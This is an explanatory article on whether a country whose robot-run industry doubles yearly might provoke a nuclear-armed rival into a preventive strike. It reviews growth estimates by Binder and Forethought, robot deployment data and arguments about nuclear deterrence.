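# Preventive strikes against a rival's growing automated industry

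## What a preventive strike is and why factories might provoke one

A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger, made when the rival is not about to attack. The best-known cases are raids on nuclear programmes. Writers on advanced AI have suggested that a country's factories could also become targets once machines can run them, and build more of them, without human workers.

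Suppose that two nuclear-armed rivals start with industries of equal size. In the first country, robots take over making machines, including more robots, and industrial output begins to double every year. In the second, output keeps growing at 3 percent a year. After two years the first country makes almost four times as much as the second, after five years about 28 times as much, and after ten years more than 700 times as much. The second country's nuclear weapons protect it at the start, but its leaders cannot be sure the weapons will still do so once the first country can produce drones, missiles and air defences by the million. They might therefore have reason to bomb the factories in the first year or two, while the gap is still small.

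No industry of this kind exists, so nobody knows from experience whether one would provoke a strike. The evidence consists of the record of how states treated rivals that grew stronger in other ways, a few economic models, and a good deal of forecasting. These different kinds of evidence are easy to confuse.

### Terms

A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later. The usual example is Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an Iraqi reactor that was not yet running. Israel's government feared what Iraq might be able to do later, and did not expect an Iraqi nuclear attack that year. A pre-emptive strike is an attack on a rival believed to be about to attack. The standard textbook case is from June 1967, when Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground while Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai, although historians still argue about whether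 Egypt meant to attack. Governments tend to call their own strikes "pre-emptive" because the word sounds more like self-defence. Bombing a robot factory would almost always be preventive, because the factory poses no immediate threat of attack.

Political scientists call the first country in the example the rising state and the second the declining state. The declining state's industry is growing too, but the state's share of the two countries' combined strength is shrinking.

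Automated production capacity means factories, machines, power supply and robots that can make goods, including more of themselves, with little or no human labour. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double its physical output or its stock of machines. With a doubling time of *T* years, output after *t* years is 2^(*t*/*T*) times its starting level. Growth of 3 percent a year gives a doubling time of about 23 years.

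The case for expecting something much faster rests on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that an AI able to do every job that people now do remotely could also operate a robot, since those jobs already require spatial reasoning and real-time control. Robots could then replace workers, the one input that factories cannot make. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The research organisation Forethought also calls this kind of fast, compounding growth an industrial explosion.

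### The comparison with nuclear programmes

People who think about attacking a rival's growing strength usually start from nuclear programmes. A bomb programme takes years, and much of the work happens in reactors and enrichment plants that foreign intelligence services have a fair chance of finding. For most of that time the programme adds nothing to the state's fighting strength, which then jumps when the first usable weapons arrive. Meanwhile the programme becomes harder to stop, as engineers move equipment underground, spread it over more sites and learn how to rebuild what they lose. A government that means to attack therefore has a reason to do it early. Robot-run industry could follow a similar course. Construction sites and power lines would appear first, output would surge later, and the industry would get better at repairing damage throughout.

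There are four differences, though, and any of them might spoil the comparison.

A plant that makes robot arms for carmakers is civilian and may never make a weapon. A government that bombed it would have to justify killing its workers by citing what the plant might make one day.

Factories are also numerous, whereas a bomb programme may depend on a handful of sites. China has more than 56,000 plants that meet its basic standard for a "smart factory", according to *探访“黑灯工厂”* (Wu and Hong, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua on "dark factories", where machines work with the lights off. Most of these plants are far from running themselves, but the figure suggests how long a target list could become, unless the industry also turns out to depend on a few sites.

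A bomb programme costs its owner money and often brings sanctions, whereas factories pay for themselves, so a government would be less willing to give them up under pressure. Foreign customers and investors also share in the gains, including some in the declining state, so that state would have something to lose by destroying the factories.

Finally, industrial growth has no threshold comparable to a first nuclear bomb, which a government can declare a line its rival must not cross. Even if the rival's industry doubles every year, the declining state could reasonably decide in any given year to wait one more. It is not obvious whether this makes an attack less likely or only makes its timing harder to predict.

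### Robots and factories in late 2026

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, publishes the standard count of factory robots. Its September 2026 release, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025 and that the number in operation rose by 9 percent to 5 million. China installed 354,000 of the new robots, or 59 percent. The United States came second with almost 38,500, about one-ninth as many as China.

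The gap in robots already at work is smaller. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) puts China's stock at around 2 million. Control Design's *US lags behind China in factory robot deployment* (2025) cites IFR's 2024 figure of 393,700 for the United States. China also has far more factory workers. It has fewer robots per worker than the United States, and many fewer than South Korea, Germany or Japan, according to an IFR ranking that the trade outlet I-Connect007 reprinted in June 2026.

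None of this resembles an industrial explosion. Growth of 9 percent a year means doubling in about eight years. IFR expects annual installations to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, and at that pace they would double in ten years. Demand in China has been strong in the industries that make machines. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that installations in metal and machinery plants rose 44 percent in 2025, to 78,700. But it also reports that IFR expects the Chinese market as a whole to grow 5 to 10 percent a year through 2029.

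An ordinary industrial robot repeats a programmed motion. An industry without workers would need machines that can change tasks as workers do, and the number of such machines is still small. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts just over 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year before. Only 13 percent, or roughly 2,900, went to manufacturing, and another 5 percent went to warehouses and logistics. More than 60 percent went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), citing later Counterpoint figures, reports about 16,000 more shipped in the third quarter, bringing the total for the year so far to over 38,000.

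Tesla has installed most of a production line designed to build a million Optimus humanoid robots a year. In October 2026, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said he expected the first deliveries to outside customers around the end of 2027. He said Tesla must first fix the robot's hands, AI and durability, since a robot could otherwise wear out after a month of use (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*).

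How well general-purpose robots work depends heavily on the test. *Models Matter* (Voigt and Haddadin, 2026) reviewed published results for the leading robot models and found success rates above 99 percent only for narrow, repeated jobs such as folding laundry, where a centimetre's error does no harm. On household tasks in unfamiliar homes, the rate was 56 percent. Stanford University's AI Index, as cited by the Institute for Economics and Peace's publication Vision of Humanity, reports that AI-powered robots fail at nine in ten everyday tasks. But the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) cites models that reached about 90 percent in unfamiliar places when software checked each attempt and triggered another try.

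Even the high figures are less impressive for a factory than they look. If its errors are independent, a robot that gets each step right 99 times in 100 will complete a 50-step assembly without a mistake only about 60 percent of the time. According to the survey of robot hands, food-service operators typically want more than 95 percent reliability before they commit to a machine, and one food-assembly system reached 75 percent after 26 hours of training.

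Machines that build machines also have to fit parts together tightly. Voigt and Haddadin tested robot arms on 22 insertion tasks with real plugs, keys and connectors, with clearances below a millimetre. Robots that learned by trial and error, with little physics built in, succeeded 5.7 percent of the time. Building more physical structure into the learning system raised this to 46.2 percent at best. A method with the physics of contact and the stages of the task built in succeeded on all 22 after less than an hour of practice on each, provided that the part's target position was known. The method also worked on four real assembly jobs from industry, and the researchers project that a two-armed version would do 150 to 200 percent of a human worker's daily output, though this projection deserves some caution because it scales up from measurements on one arm. Precise assembly does not look like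 a permanent barrier, but for now it takes engineers who understand the task and set the robot up for it, and an automated industry would have to do without their labour.

The factories closest to running without workers are in China. Wu and Hong visited a Shenyang Machine Tool plant at ten in the evening and saw almost nobody. Driverless carts took workpieces to a dozen or more large machining centres, and robot arms loaded the machines. A manager said that one worker used to look after one or two machines and load them by hand, and that the automated line had raised efficiency by 50 percent. The company makes machine tools, so machines there already make parts for other machines. At an ore-processing plant belonging to the steelmaker Ansteel, staff run the whole process from a control room two kilometres away.

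These are showcase sites in a state news agency's report, and a factory with an empty floor can still have people working in its control room. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes an electric-motor line in Pohang, South Korea, where robots worked without fences while people brought in the materials and took away the finished motors. *ROSA* (2026), a paper on software for fleets of factory robots, describes the promising near-term "robot factory" as one where human operators supervise and handle exceptions. Lou Lingtong, who manages a Chinese company that makes sewing robots, says in Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) that humanoids do individual processes well but cannot yet run an entire production flow without people. Lou expects coordinated work across several tasks to begin to scale between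 2028 and 2030.

The software is especially weak at handling exceptions. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) assessed robot models for industry and found that about half could handle several kinds of task and 31 percent could cope with changed surroundings, but fewer than 1 percent had a way to fall back on their own when something went wrong. Automation also creates new work. In *Automation And Robotics Will Not Solve Your Workforce Problem*, Zitz (2026) expects demand to move from machine operators to technicians and trainers. An industry that copied itself would have to automate those jobs too, along with mining, transport and building new plants.

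These numbers are a poor basis for a forecast. If Binder is right, control rather than hardware has held robots back, and AGI would remove that limit in many industries at about the same time. The present stock of robots would then matter mainly as a starting point. If skilled hands and durable parts are themselves hard to build, as Tesla's engineers are finding, the change would come more slowly even with very capable AI.

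### What would have to be true

For a strike to tempt a government, six conditions would have to hold together, or its leaders would have to believe that they did.

1. **Fast growth.** The rival's automated production capacity doubles in a year or two, instead of the eight years or so that the world's stock of robots now takes.
2. **A widening gap.** The declining state cannot soon start the same kind of growth itself. A two-year head start means four times the production when output doubles yearly, as Binder points out, but once both sides are doubling at that rate the ratio stays at four.
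3. **Military use of the gap.** The rising state can turn its extra output into weapons or defences that endanger even a country with nuclear forces.
4. **A workable strike.** An attack would set the industry back by much longer than the rising state needs to repair the damage.
5. **A bearable cost.** The attacker expects to survive the reply, which could be nuclear, and to live with the loss of trade and allies. A larger attack would do more harm to the factories and also give the victim more reason to answer with everything it has.
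6. **No believable promise.** The rising state cannot convince its rival that it will not exploit its strength later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and the essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* names it among the reasons why a state that is falling behind might see no better option than to start a war early.

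## How fast automated industry could grow

A rich country cannot double its industry in a few years simply by building twice as many factories, mainly because it would not have enough workers to run them. Similarly, a bakery whose ten bakers can keep ten ovens busy gains a little from an eleventh oven and hardly anything from a twentieth. Binder points out that Americans consume about four-fifths of what their economy produces, and that most of the remaining fifth replaces worn-out equipment instead of adding to it. If they invested much more than that, there would be no one to run the additional machines.

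A bakery with a fixed number of bakers gains less from each oven it adds. If it could buy bakers the way it buys ovens, the twentieth oven would add as much as the tenth. A standard growth equation describes the same effect for a whole economy: Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is technology. With α at one-third, a common textbook value, doubling capital alone raises output by 26 percent, while doubling both capital and labour raises it by 100 percent. Factories can't make workers today, so L grows slowly and limits how fast output can grow. If factories could make robot workers, labour would become another kind of capital, and the equation would simplify to Y = A × K. Doubling capital would then double output, even without new inventions.

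### Three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe as rough, divides the process into three stages.

In the first, people still do the physical work but AI directs them. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch and advise them as they work. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They combine three factors: better guidance makes each worker about twice as productive, better planning makes firms about three times as productive, and the number of manual workers doubles as people leave office jobs that AI has taken over.

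Tenfold looks high because the best firms owe part of their lead to good workers, so multiplying the first two factors probably counts some of the same gain twice. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the technical posts behind his essay, Binder is much more cautious about a similar gap. A plant near the top of its industry gets about 50 percent more from the same inputs than an average plant, and Binder assumes that AI could close only about a third of the spread, since the rest reflects prices, location and errors in the data. On that basis, better management would add perhaps a sixth to output. Good advice also cannot supply the much larger amounts of steel and electricity needed for ten times the output.

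In the second stage, robots replace the manual workers. A large set of factories, making parts for one another's machines, would be able to reproduce as a whole, though no single robot would copy itself. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) gives a test for when such growth can sustain itself. Leaving aside a term for learning, each working robot must add more than one other robot before it wears out. A robot that lasts ten years has much longer to do this than one that wears out in a month, as Musk said Optimus might. Nobody has production data from which to estimate how fast robots would add new ones, because no robots yet build robots without people.

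The third stage is far more speculative. Very small machines would do the building, since small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. Davidson and Hadshar use animals as a guide to how fast this growth could get. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. A government worried about its rival's factories would have to decide whether to strike long before anyone reached this stage.

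### Two rough estimates of a one-year doubling

One way to estimate the speed of the second stage is to divide the value of factories' capital by their yearly output, which gives the time they would take to produce their own value in new equipment. A $1 billion plant that makes $1 billion of equipment a year would take one year, and a plant half as productive would take two. For US manufacturing in 2022, Davidson and Hadshar divide $5.4 trillion of capital by $2.6 trillion of output and get about two years.

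Their note gives both sums in billions, evidently instead of trillions. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, in *U.S. KTI industries, by value added and share of GDP* (2024), puts manufacturing's output that year at $2,894 billion. Hotels and other lodging held $579 billion of fixed assets, according to Bureau of Economic Analysis figures in CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, so $5.4 billion cannot be right for all of manufacturing. Dividing $5.4 trillion by the higher output figure lowers the answer slightly, to 1.9 years.

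Davidson and Hadshar then correct the estimate in both directions. Complicated factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation leaves out wages, which are very roughly half the cost of making equipment. But a factory without people can run all night, which they think more than makes up for the cost of the robots. They also expect capable AI managers to cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and so arrive at a year or less. The result depends mostly on that last step, which is a guess. The method also counts a dollar of breakfast cereal the same as a dollar of machine tools.

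The other estimate starts from a single robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot running around the clock would work three times as many hours and, with good direction, might do twice as much per hour, so its work would be worth about $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

This estimate is too short, because the $100,000 includes only a small share of the factory's cost. Owners now spread that cost over about ten years. If robots doubled every year, factories would have to pay for themselves in one year, making the yearly charge ten times as high. Building factories in weeks, if it were possible, would also cost far more than building them in the usual year or two. Both problems shrink if the doubling time is about two years, so Davidson and Hadshar raise their estimate to between one and two years. They then lower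 it to a year or less, arguing that perhaps half of a robot's cost goes to human brainwork that AI could do almost free.

The note puts less weight on this method than on the other. Its closing forecast that initial doubling times will be "a few years" is hard to reconcile with the one-year figure it gives elsewhere.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a simpler example. If automated factories take two years to copy themselves, and three-quarters of them are making copies at any time, the stock grows by 75 percent every two years and doubles in about 2.5 years. All these figures are close together, but they are not independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting the comparison of output with capital, Davidson commented on Binder's drafts, and MacAskill works with Davidson at Forethought.

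### Binder's calculation

Binder's method deals with the breakfast cereal problem by using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used his method to work out how fast industry could rearm. The US tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables record the equipment and buildings that industries hold.

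Suppose that nobody consumes anything and every industry grows at the same yearly rate *g*. Each industry's output then has only three uses, and the whole economy must satisfy

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

where *x* lists the output of every industry, *A* gives the goods that each industry uses up per dollar of output, *D* the goods that replace worn-out equipment, and *K* the equipment and buildings that each industry needs in place. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the largest *g* that any mix of industries can sustain. With a single industry the formula is simple. If a dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and 5 cents of wear, and takes 65 cents' worth of machines to produce, then 45 cents are left for new machines, and *g* is 0.45 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.69 a year. Dividing 0.693 by *g* gives the doubling time, which here is one year.

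For the real tables, *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds the obstacles one at a time. Converted into doubling times, in years, Binder's results are:

| Obstacles included so far | Today's working hours | Round the clock, with stops for maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Dearer mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
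| Households consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The delays in the table average one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Materials go into a building gradually, so an average delay of six months corresponds to about a year of construction. Most factories now take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

In the August 2026 essay, Binder gives rounder numbers. The economy doubles in well under two years when construction delays are included. If owners reinvest only half of what the economy makes, it doubles every 20 months. Without fossil fuels, doubling takes closer to two years than one.

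The price of robots has little effect on how fast the economy could grow. Even if robots cost ten times as much as Binder assumes and needed ten times the computing power, the doubling time with round-the-clock work would rise only from 0.9 to 1.5 years. Growth depends much more on how much equipment an economy needs for each dollar of output. Old-fashioned industries would therefore grow faster. A steel mill of 1947 employed many workers and relatively few machines, which is an advantage once workers are cheap to make. On Binder's figures, the maximum growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since then. He gets doubling times of four to eight months when he lets each industry choose among old and new methods and drops offices and other things that only human workers need.

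Estimates for individual countries are more useful for assessing a contest between two of them. Using coarser data, Binder estimates a doubling time of 1.3 years for the United States, 1.4 for Japan and 1.8 for Germany. He found no reliable figures for China, but told a reader that he would expect it to grow somewhat faster because its industry uses more labour.

### The slow first years

These speeds apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which no country has. Machinery makes up about 1 percent of US output today and would make up 17 percent in Binder's fastest-growing economy. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines how quickly the United States could shift from its current mix to that one, assuming that robots and AI could replace all workers from the first day and that nobody's living standard fell.

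Machine-building and basic metals could double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities grow slowest because they are already large and need a lot of equipment to expand. Binder treats them as the best single measure of the whole economy's size. They double in 2.4 years if factories run around the clock and new plants work as soon as someone pays for them. With realistic delays and saving, doubling takes four to five years. In one middle case, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. If factories run around the clock, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year.

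An all-knowing planner chooses every investment in this model, so a real economy would probably be slower to start. But a country might have built many robots and machine tools before AI could do every job, which would save time. Either way, a rival would see several years of heavy construction before total output rose sharply.

### When a lead widens

A rival can grow fast without continuing to widen its relative lead. Binder's fourfold lead from a two-year head start stays fourfold once both countries' industries double every year. More generally, if both double every *T* years, a head start of *h* years makes the leader 2^(*h*/*T*) times as large as the follower.

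Even the fourfold lead would take time to appear. In Binder's middle case for the build-out, the leader's energy output quadruples in 6.6 years. A follower that started at the same size two years later would have more than doubled its own output by then, so the leader would be a little less than twice as large.

The ratio between two countries' output keeps growing if one reinvests more than the other. Binder gives the example of two countries of equal size that could both grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first has about twice the output of the second after two years, and the ratio keeps doubling about every two years. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that authoritarian governments would have the advantage, since they can hold down consumption and ignore environmental rules. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*,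 MacAskill and Davidson discuss whether such governments might lose the race to AGI but still win the industrial one. So a democracy that is ahead in AI could still be the declining state.

Growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger would also widen a lead. Davidson explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), with the formula

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

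where *Y*₀ is the starting size of the economy and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times the current size, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Say that one country starts at 2 and another at 1, with *k* at 0.05. The first grows at 10 percent a year to begin with and the second at 5 percent. After five years the larger country is three times the size of the smaller, after eight years six times, and after nine years eleven times. In the tenth year the formula makes it infinitely large, so the formula must fail before then.

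There is some reason to expect a milder version of this, because goods tend to get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them, and cheaper robots would multiply faster. Davidson and Hadshar collect estimates from other industries and conclude that the number of robots would probably double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and that the number at first doubles once a year. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months. If this pattern continued indefinitely, all the doublings would happen within six years.

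*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth in AI research settles back into an ordinary exponential if each round of improvement takes some minimum time. Factories also take time to build, and Binder's construction delays have a similar effect. If *r* is the growth rate without delays and *τ* is the delay, the actual growth rate *g* satisfies *g* = *r* × e^(−*gτ*). With a delay of half a year, making the equipment ten times as productive raises the growth rate only about fourfold. Once two countries have both hit such a limit, the leader keeps the lead it has by then, but that lead stops growing.

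### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Davidson uses his formula to ask whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by growing, without threatening anyone or breaking any rules. Such an advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. If larger economies grow faster, the largest ends up with nearly all of the world's output.

Trade is the first difficulty, because countries that trade freely grow as one unit. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it tried to grow alone, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To avoid this, a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already have that much, and Davidson thinks the United States might get there by itself through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose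 eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a comparable rise would give the United States about 70 percent. A share of a quarter cannot rise eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight gives roughly that figure.

A second objection is that no country can make everything it needs. The most advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third, leaving each country's share of world output unchanged. A country whose economy doubled every year would make up the loss in about 19 months. This seems too optimistic, because self-sufficiency varies a lot between countries. A country that lacked a single essential machine might lose much more than two-thirds of its output while its rivals lost less. Davidson considers a gradual separation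 more plausible than a sudden one.

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that technology spreads. Other countries can copy what the leader has to invent, which is how Japan and later China grew so much faster than the United States in the 20th century. A company that sells access to its AI lets foreign competitors train their own models on the AI's answers, and a company that sells robots cannot stop a buyer from taking one apart to copy it. American AI firms would also want to sell to places that already have factories and skilled workers. Davidson pictures American AI directing German workers as they use German machines to build better robots, which would then be in Germany.

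To stay ahead, the leader would have to forbid many of these sales, at great cost to its own companies. Davidson can imagine a small group doing this after seizing power, or the United States and its allies restricting sales to authoritarian countries by extending their current limits on chip exports. He concludes that a leading country or bloc could probably outgrow the rest if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop the spread of technology, but he does not know whether any would.

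He deliberately leaves out whether other countries would use force to prevent it, but the two questions are connected. A country that expects to have the same robots in three years has a good reason to wait rather than attack, but it loses that reason if the leading country blocks the spread of its technology.

### Reasons to doubt fast growth

All these estimates assume that machines can do every job that production needs. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, considers what happens if they cannot. Moravec's paradox is that abstract reasoning is fairly easy for computers, while seeing, walking and handling things are very hard. In Bara's numerical example, physical work takes ten million times as much computing as mental work. AI takes over mental work after about 11.5 years, but physical work only after about 92. In between, people in physical jobs keep earning about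 half of all income.

The 92-year figure depends on two assumptions that both look weak. One is that the world's computing power grows by only 22 percent a year. If it doubled every year, the same example would give about 27 years. The other is the factor of ten million. Voigt and Haddadin's robot arms succeeded at precise insertion, which suggests that better methods can replace a lot of computing. Still, Bara has a point that a few jobs that are hard to automate could delay everything else.

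Binder answers that a few stubborn jobs would not hold back growth for some time. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move over to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again. That is more than four doublings, easily enough to upset a balance of power. But this assumes the freed workers can learn the remaining tasks, which might be the ones that need years of training, such as repairing chip-making equipment.

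The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* traces forecasts by Davidson and others to the equation Y = AK, in which returns to capital do not diminish. Binder answers part of this criticism by deriving growth from what industries buy. But he also assumes in his tables that doubling the inputs doubles the output, except where he adjusts for mining and energy.

The industry averages in the tables can also hide a chokepoint, a part of the production chain that is hard to replace and without which the rest stops. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that advanced chips could be the bottleneck, since their supply chain is extremely complex and slow to expand. Binder doubted it, because chips make up a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs. But chips could still limit growth if nothing works without them, even if they are a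 small share of the cost. Binder admitted that he had not looked into it in detail and that the problem might be hidden within a larger sector.

Energy is the tightest limit on growth that Binder has found. In his tables, an electricity supply built from solar panels takes 1.6 years to produce enough to pay for its own replacement, far longer than any other industry he lists. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the maximum growth rate at 1.15 a year with today's energy sources, which means doubling in about seven months, and 0.48 with solar power alone, which means doubling in 1.4 years. Even the solar rate may be too high. One of his solar estimates includes only four hours of batteries, and Binder agreed when a reader objected that this was too little for a reliable supply. An economy trying to grow quickly would probably burn coal and gas. Binder thinks much lighter panels,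 built to last one year instead of 25, could eventually let the energy system double in weeks, but they would need materials that no one yet makes at scale.

Metals would run short more slowly. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of machines and buildings would mean mining about as much again, some 800 million tonnes. Known reserves are 980 million tonnes. After that, miners would have to work poorer ores, and manufacturers would switch to aluminium, which is abundant and carries current well enough for most purposes. Binder finds that poorer ores of all kinds would lower a yearly growth rate of 0.79 by only about 0.02. This estimate covers running the mines once they exist, but not the time needed to find the ore and get permission to dig. In the later posts, he assumes that AGI removes regulatory delays altogether.

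The sun's energy output also limits growth, but that limit comes too late to matter here. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) calculates that energy use growing at 1 percent a year would reach the sun's entire output in 3,000 years. By the same formula, energy use that doubled every year would reach it in about 43 years, while two rivals could become dangerously unequal within the first five years.

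Another objection is that nobody would want so many goods. One of Binder's readers asked who would be buying a car every other day. In a consumer market, growth might well slow once people had what they wanted. Another reader replied that an arms race has no such limit. Two governments that feared each other might indeed keep buying long after their citizens had stopped.

New technology also takes time to spread within a country. In *AI in 2040*, a podcast from the research group Epoch AI, a researcher says that AI has so far spread extraordinarily fast. But the AI that has spread is mostly software, which people can start using the same day. A factory owner has to order robots, install them and rearrange the plant. The stock of factory robots grew by only 9 percent in 2025. Binder accepts that such delays could put off an industrial explosion by a few years but denies that they could prevent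 one. A delay of a few years might still matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to attack, especially if its own industry could catch up in that time.

Most economists do not expect AI to bring extremely rapid growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several forecasts. In two cautious ones, AI adds 0.12 and 0.68 percentage points to annual growth over a decade. In a scenario by the economists Korinek and Suh, machines take over all work within 20 years and annual growth rises from 2 to 18 percent, which would double output in a little over four years. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks annual growth of 30 percent or more is possible.

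The forecasters at the two ends mostly disagree about what AI will be able to do. Binder objects that one well-known estimate of about 1 percent over ten years in effect froze AI at its 2023 abilities, which the models of late 2026 far exceed. He also says that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation will not happen, and he accepts that this may be right. His own calculation starts after full automation has arrived. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, criticizes this limit, saying that Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. Doubling every one to two years is a reasonable estimate for a fully automated economy once the slow first years are over. Nobody has a comparably good estimate of when, or whether, a country will have such an economy.

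## Whether greater output would threaten a nuclear-armed rival

A country whose industry doubled every year would still have to turn its extra output, such as robots and steel, into weapons, stockpile them, and organise forces that could use them. It would then have to find a way to use those forces against a nuclear-armed rival without losing its own cities. If it could not, the rival would have much less reason to bomb its factories.

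### From factories to forces

Larger economies tend to pay for larger armed forces. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, found that the size of an economy and its income per head account for 81 percent of the variation in military spending. Most governments also spend far less than they could. The median in their data is 1.9 percent of GDP, so a frightened government could multiply its military budget several times without waiting for its economy to grow.

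A rising state would have to choose between arms and growth, because machines that are making drones can't make more machines at the same time. An automated industry that could double every year by reinvesting all its output would double only every two years if the government put half of that output into weapons from the start. If the government instead made no weapons for five years and then switched entirely to weapons, it could make more in the next three months than the first policy would have produced in all five years. Real factories could not switch overnight, but a government that expected peace for a while would still do well to wait. Its rival could then learn little about the danger by counting weapons.

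A state also needs time to turn weapons into a working force. The political scientist James Fearon argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even if AGI produced brilliant ideas about drone swarms, people would have to settle thousands of details before a factory could make them, and thousands more before an army could fight with them. The podcast interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* adds that testing new weapons and rewriting military doctrine take far longer than the technical advance. Automated forces would need fewer trained soldiers, which might shorten the delay, but their commanders would still have to find out how the machines fail in battle.

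### What military spending has bought

Benmelech and Monteiro also tested whether countries that spend more win more often. Their data cover 161 countries over 75 years, but only about 30 percent of the conflicts have a clear winner. That left roughly 200 cases, where a case is one country in one conflict.

Countries that spent more were only slightly more likely to win. A 12 percent increase in spending, typical from one year to the next, raised the chance of winning by about 0.3 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 61 percent. (One passage in the paper gives this as the effect of spending 1 percent more, but the regression results fit 12 percent.) If the same relationship held for much larger differences, a country that spent ten times as much would be only about 6.5 points more likely to win. Differences in spending account for 3 percent of the variation in who won.

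A declining state shouldn't take much comfort from this. Most of the conflicts in the data are civil wars, where military spending often does little against rebels the army cannot find. The calculation also uses each country's own spending, not its spending relative to the enemy's. Benmelech and Monteiro think the true effect may be larger, partly because nobody attacks countries that look too strong to beat, so the data include no such wars. Rivals also tend to answer a build-up with one of their own, which hides some of its effect. And no nuclear-armed state has fought an opponent with 28 times its output, the gap after five years in the example of yearly doubling.

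Higher spending seems to reduce a country's own battle deaths more reliably than it brings victory. Countries that spent 12 percent more suffered 3.4 percent fewer battle deaths, though Benmelech and Monteiro warn that their method may exaggerate the effect. A rising state that fought with machines instead of people could lose even fewer soldiers, which might make it more willing to consider war.

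### Why a rich country cannot safely invade North Korea

Fearon argues that a country could succeed at every one of these steps and still be unable to invade a nuclear-armed rival that has a secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an enemy's first attack and retaliate. Such a rival could destroy the invader's cities even while losing every battle. Before nuclear weapons, its survival would have depended on the size of its army, and therefore on its economy and allies.

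His example is North Korea. It has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 percent of the United States' and 2 percent of China's, and its economy is tiny. In an earlier age it would have needed a powerful ally to survive a determined attack by a great power. Now it can deter an invasion by itself. The United States, with thousands more warheads, has not even managed to stop Kim Jong Un's government from developing nuclear weapons.

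North Korea is a useful example because the American economy is already very roughly a thousand times the size of its economy. Starting from equal size, a country whose economy doubled every year for ten years while its rival's grew at 3 percent a year would have a smaller advantage. But the example is an imperfect test, because the United States has never put a large part of its economy into disarming North Korea. An attack would also endanger Seoul, which is within reach of the North's conventional missiles, and might bring in China. A government that thought its own survival was at stake might try much harder to disarm its rival.

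Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which the two sides bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may bid higher. Greater wealth is not much help in such a crisis, because each side is risking its cities.

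A rising state could escape this only by destroying nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons before launch or stopping nearly all that were launched. Fearon thinks neither is likely.

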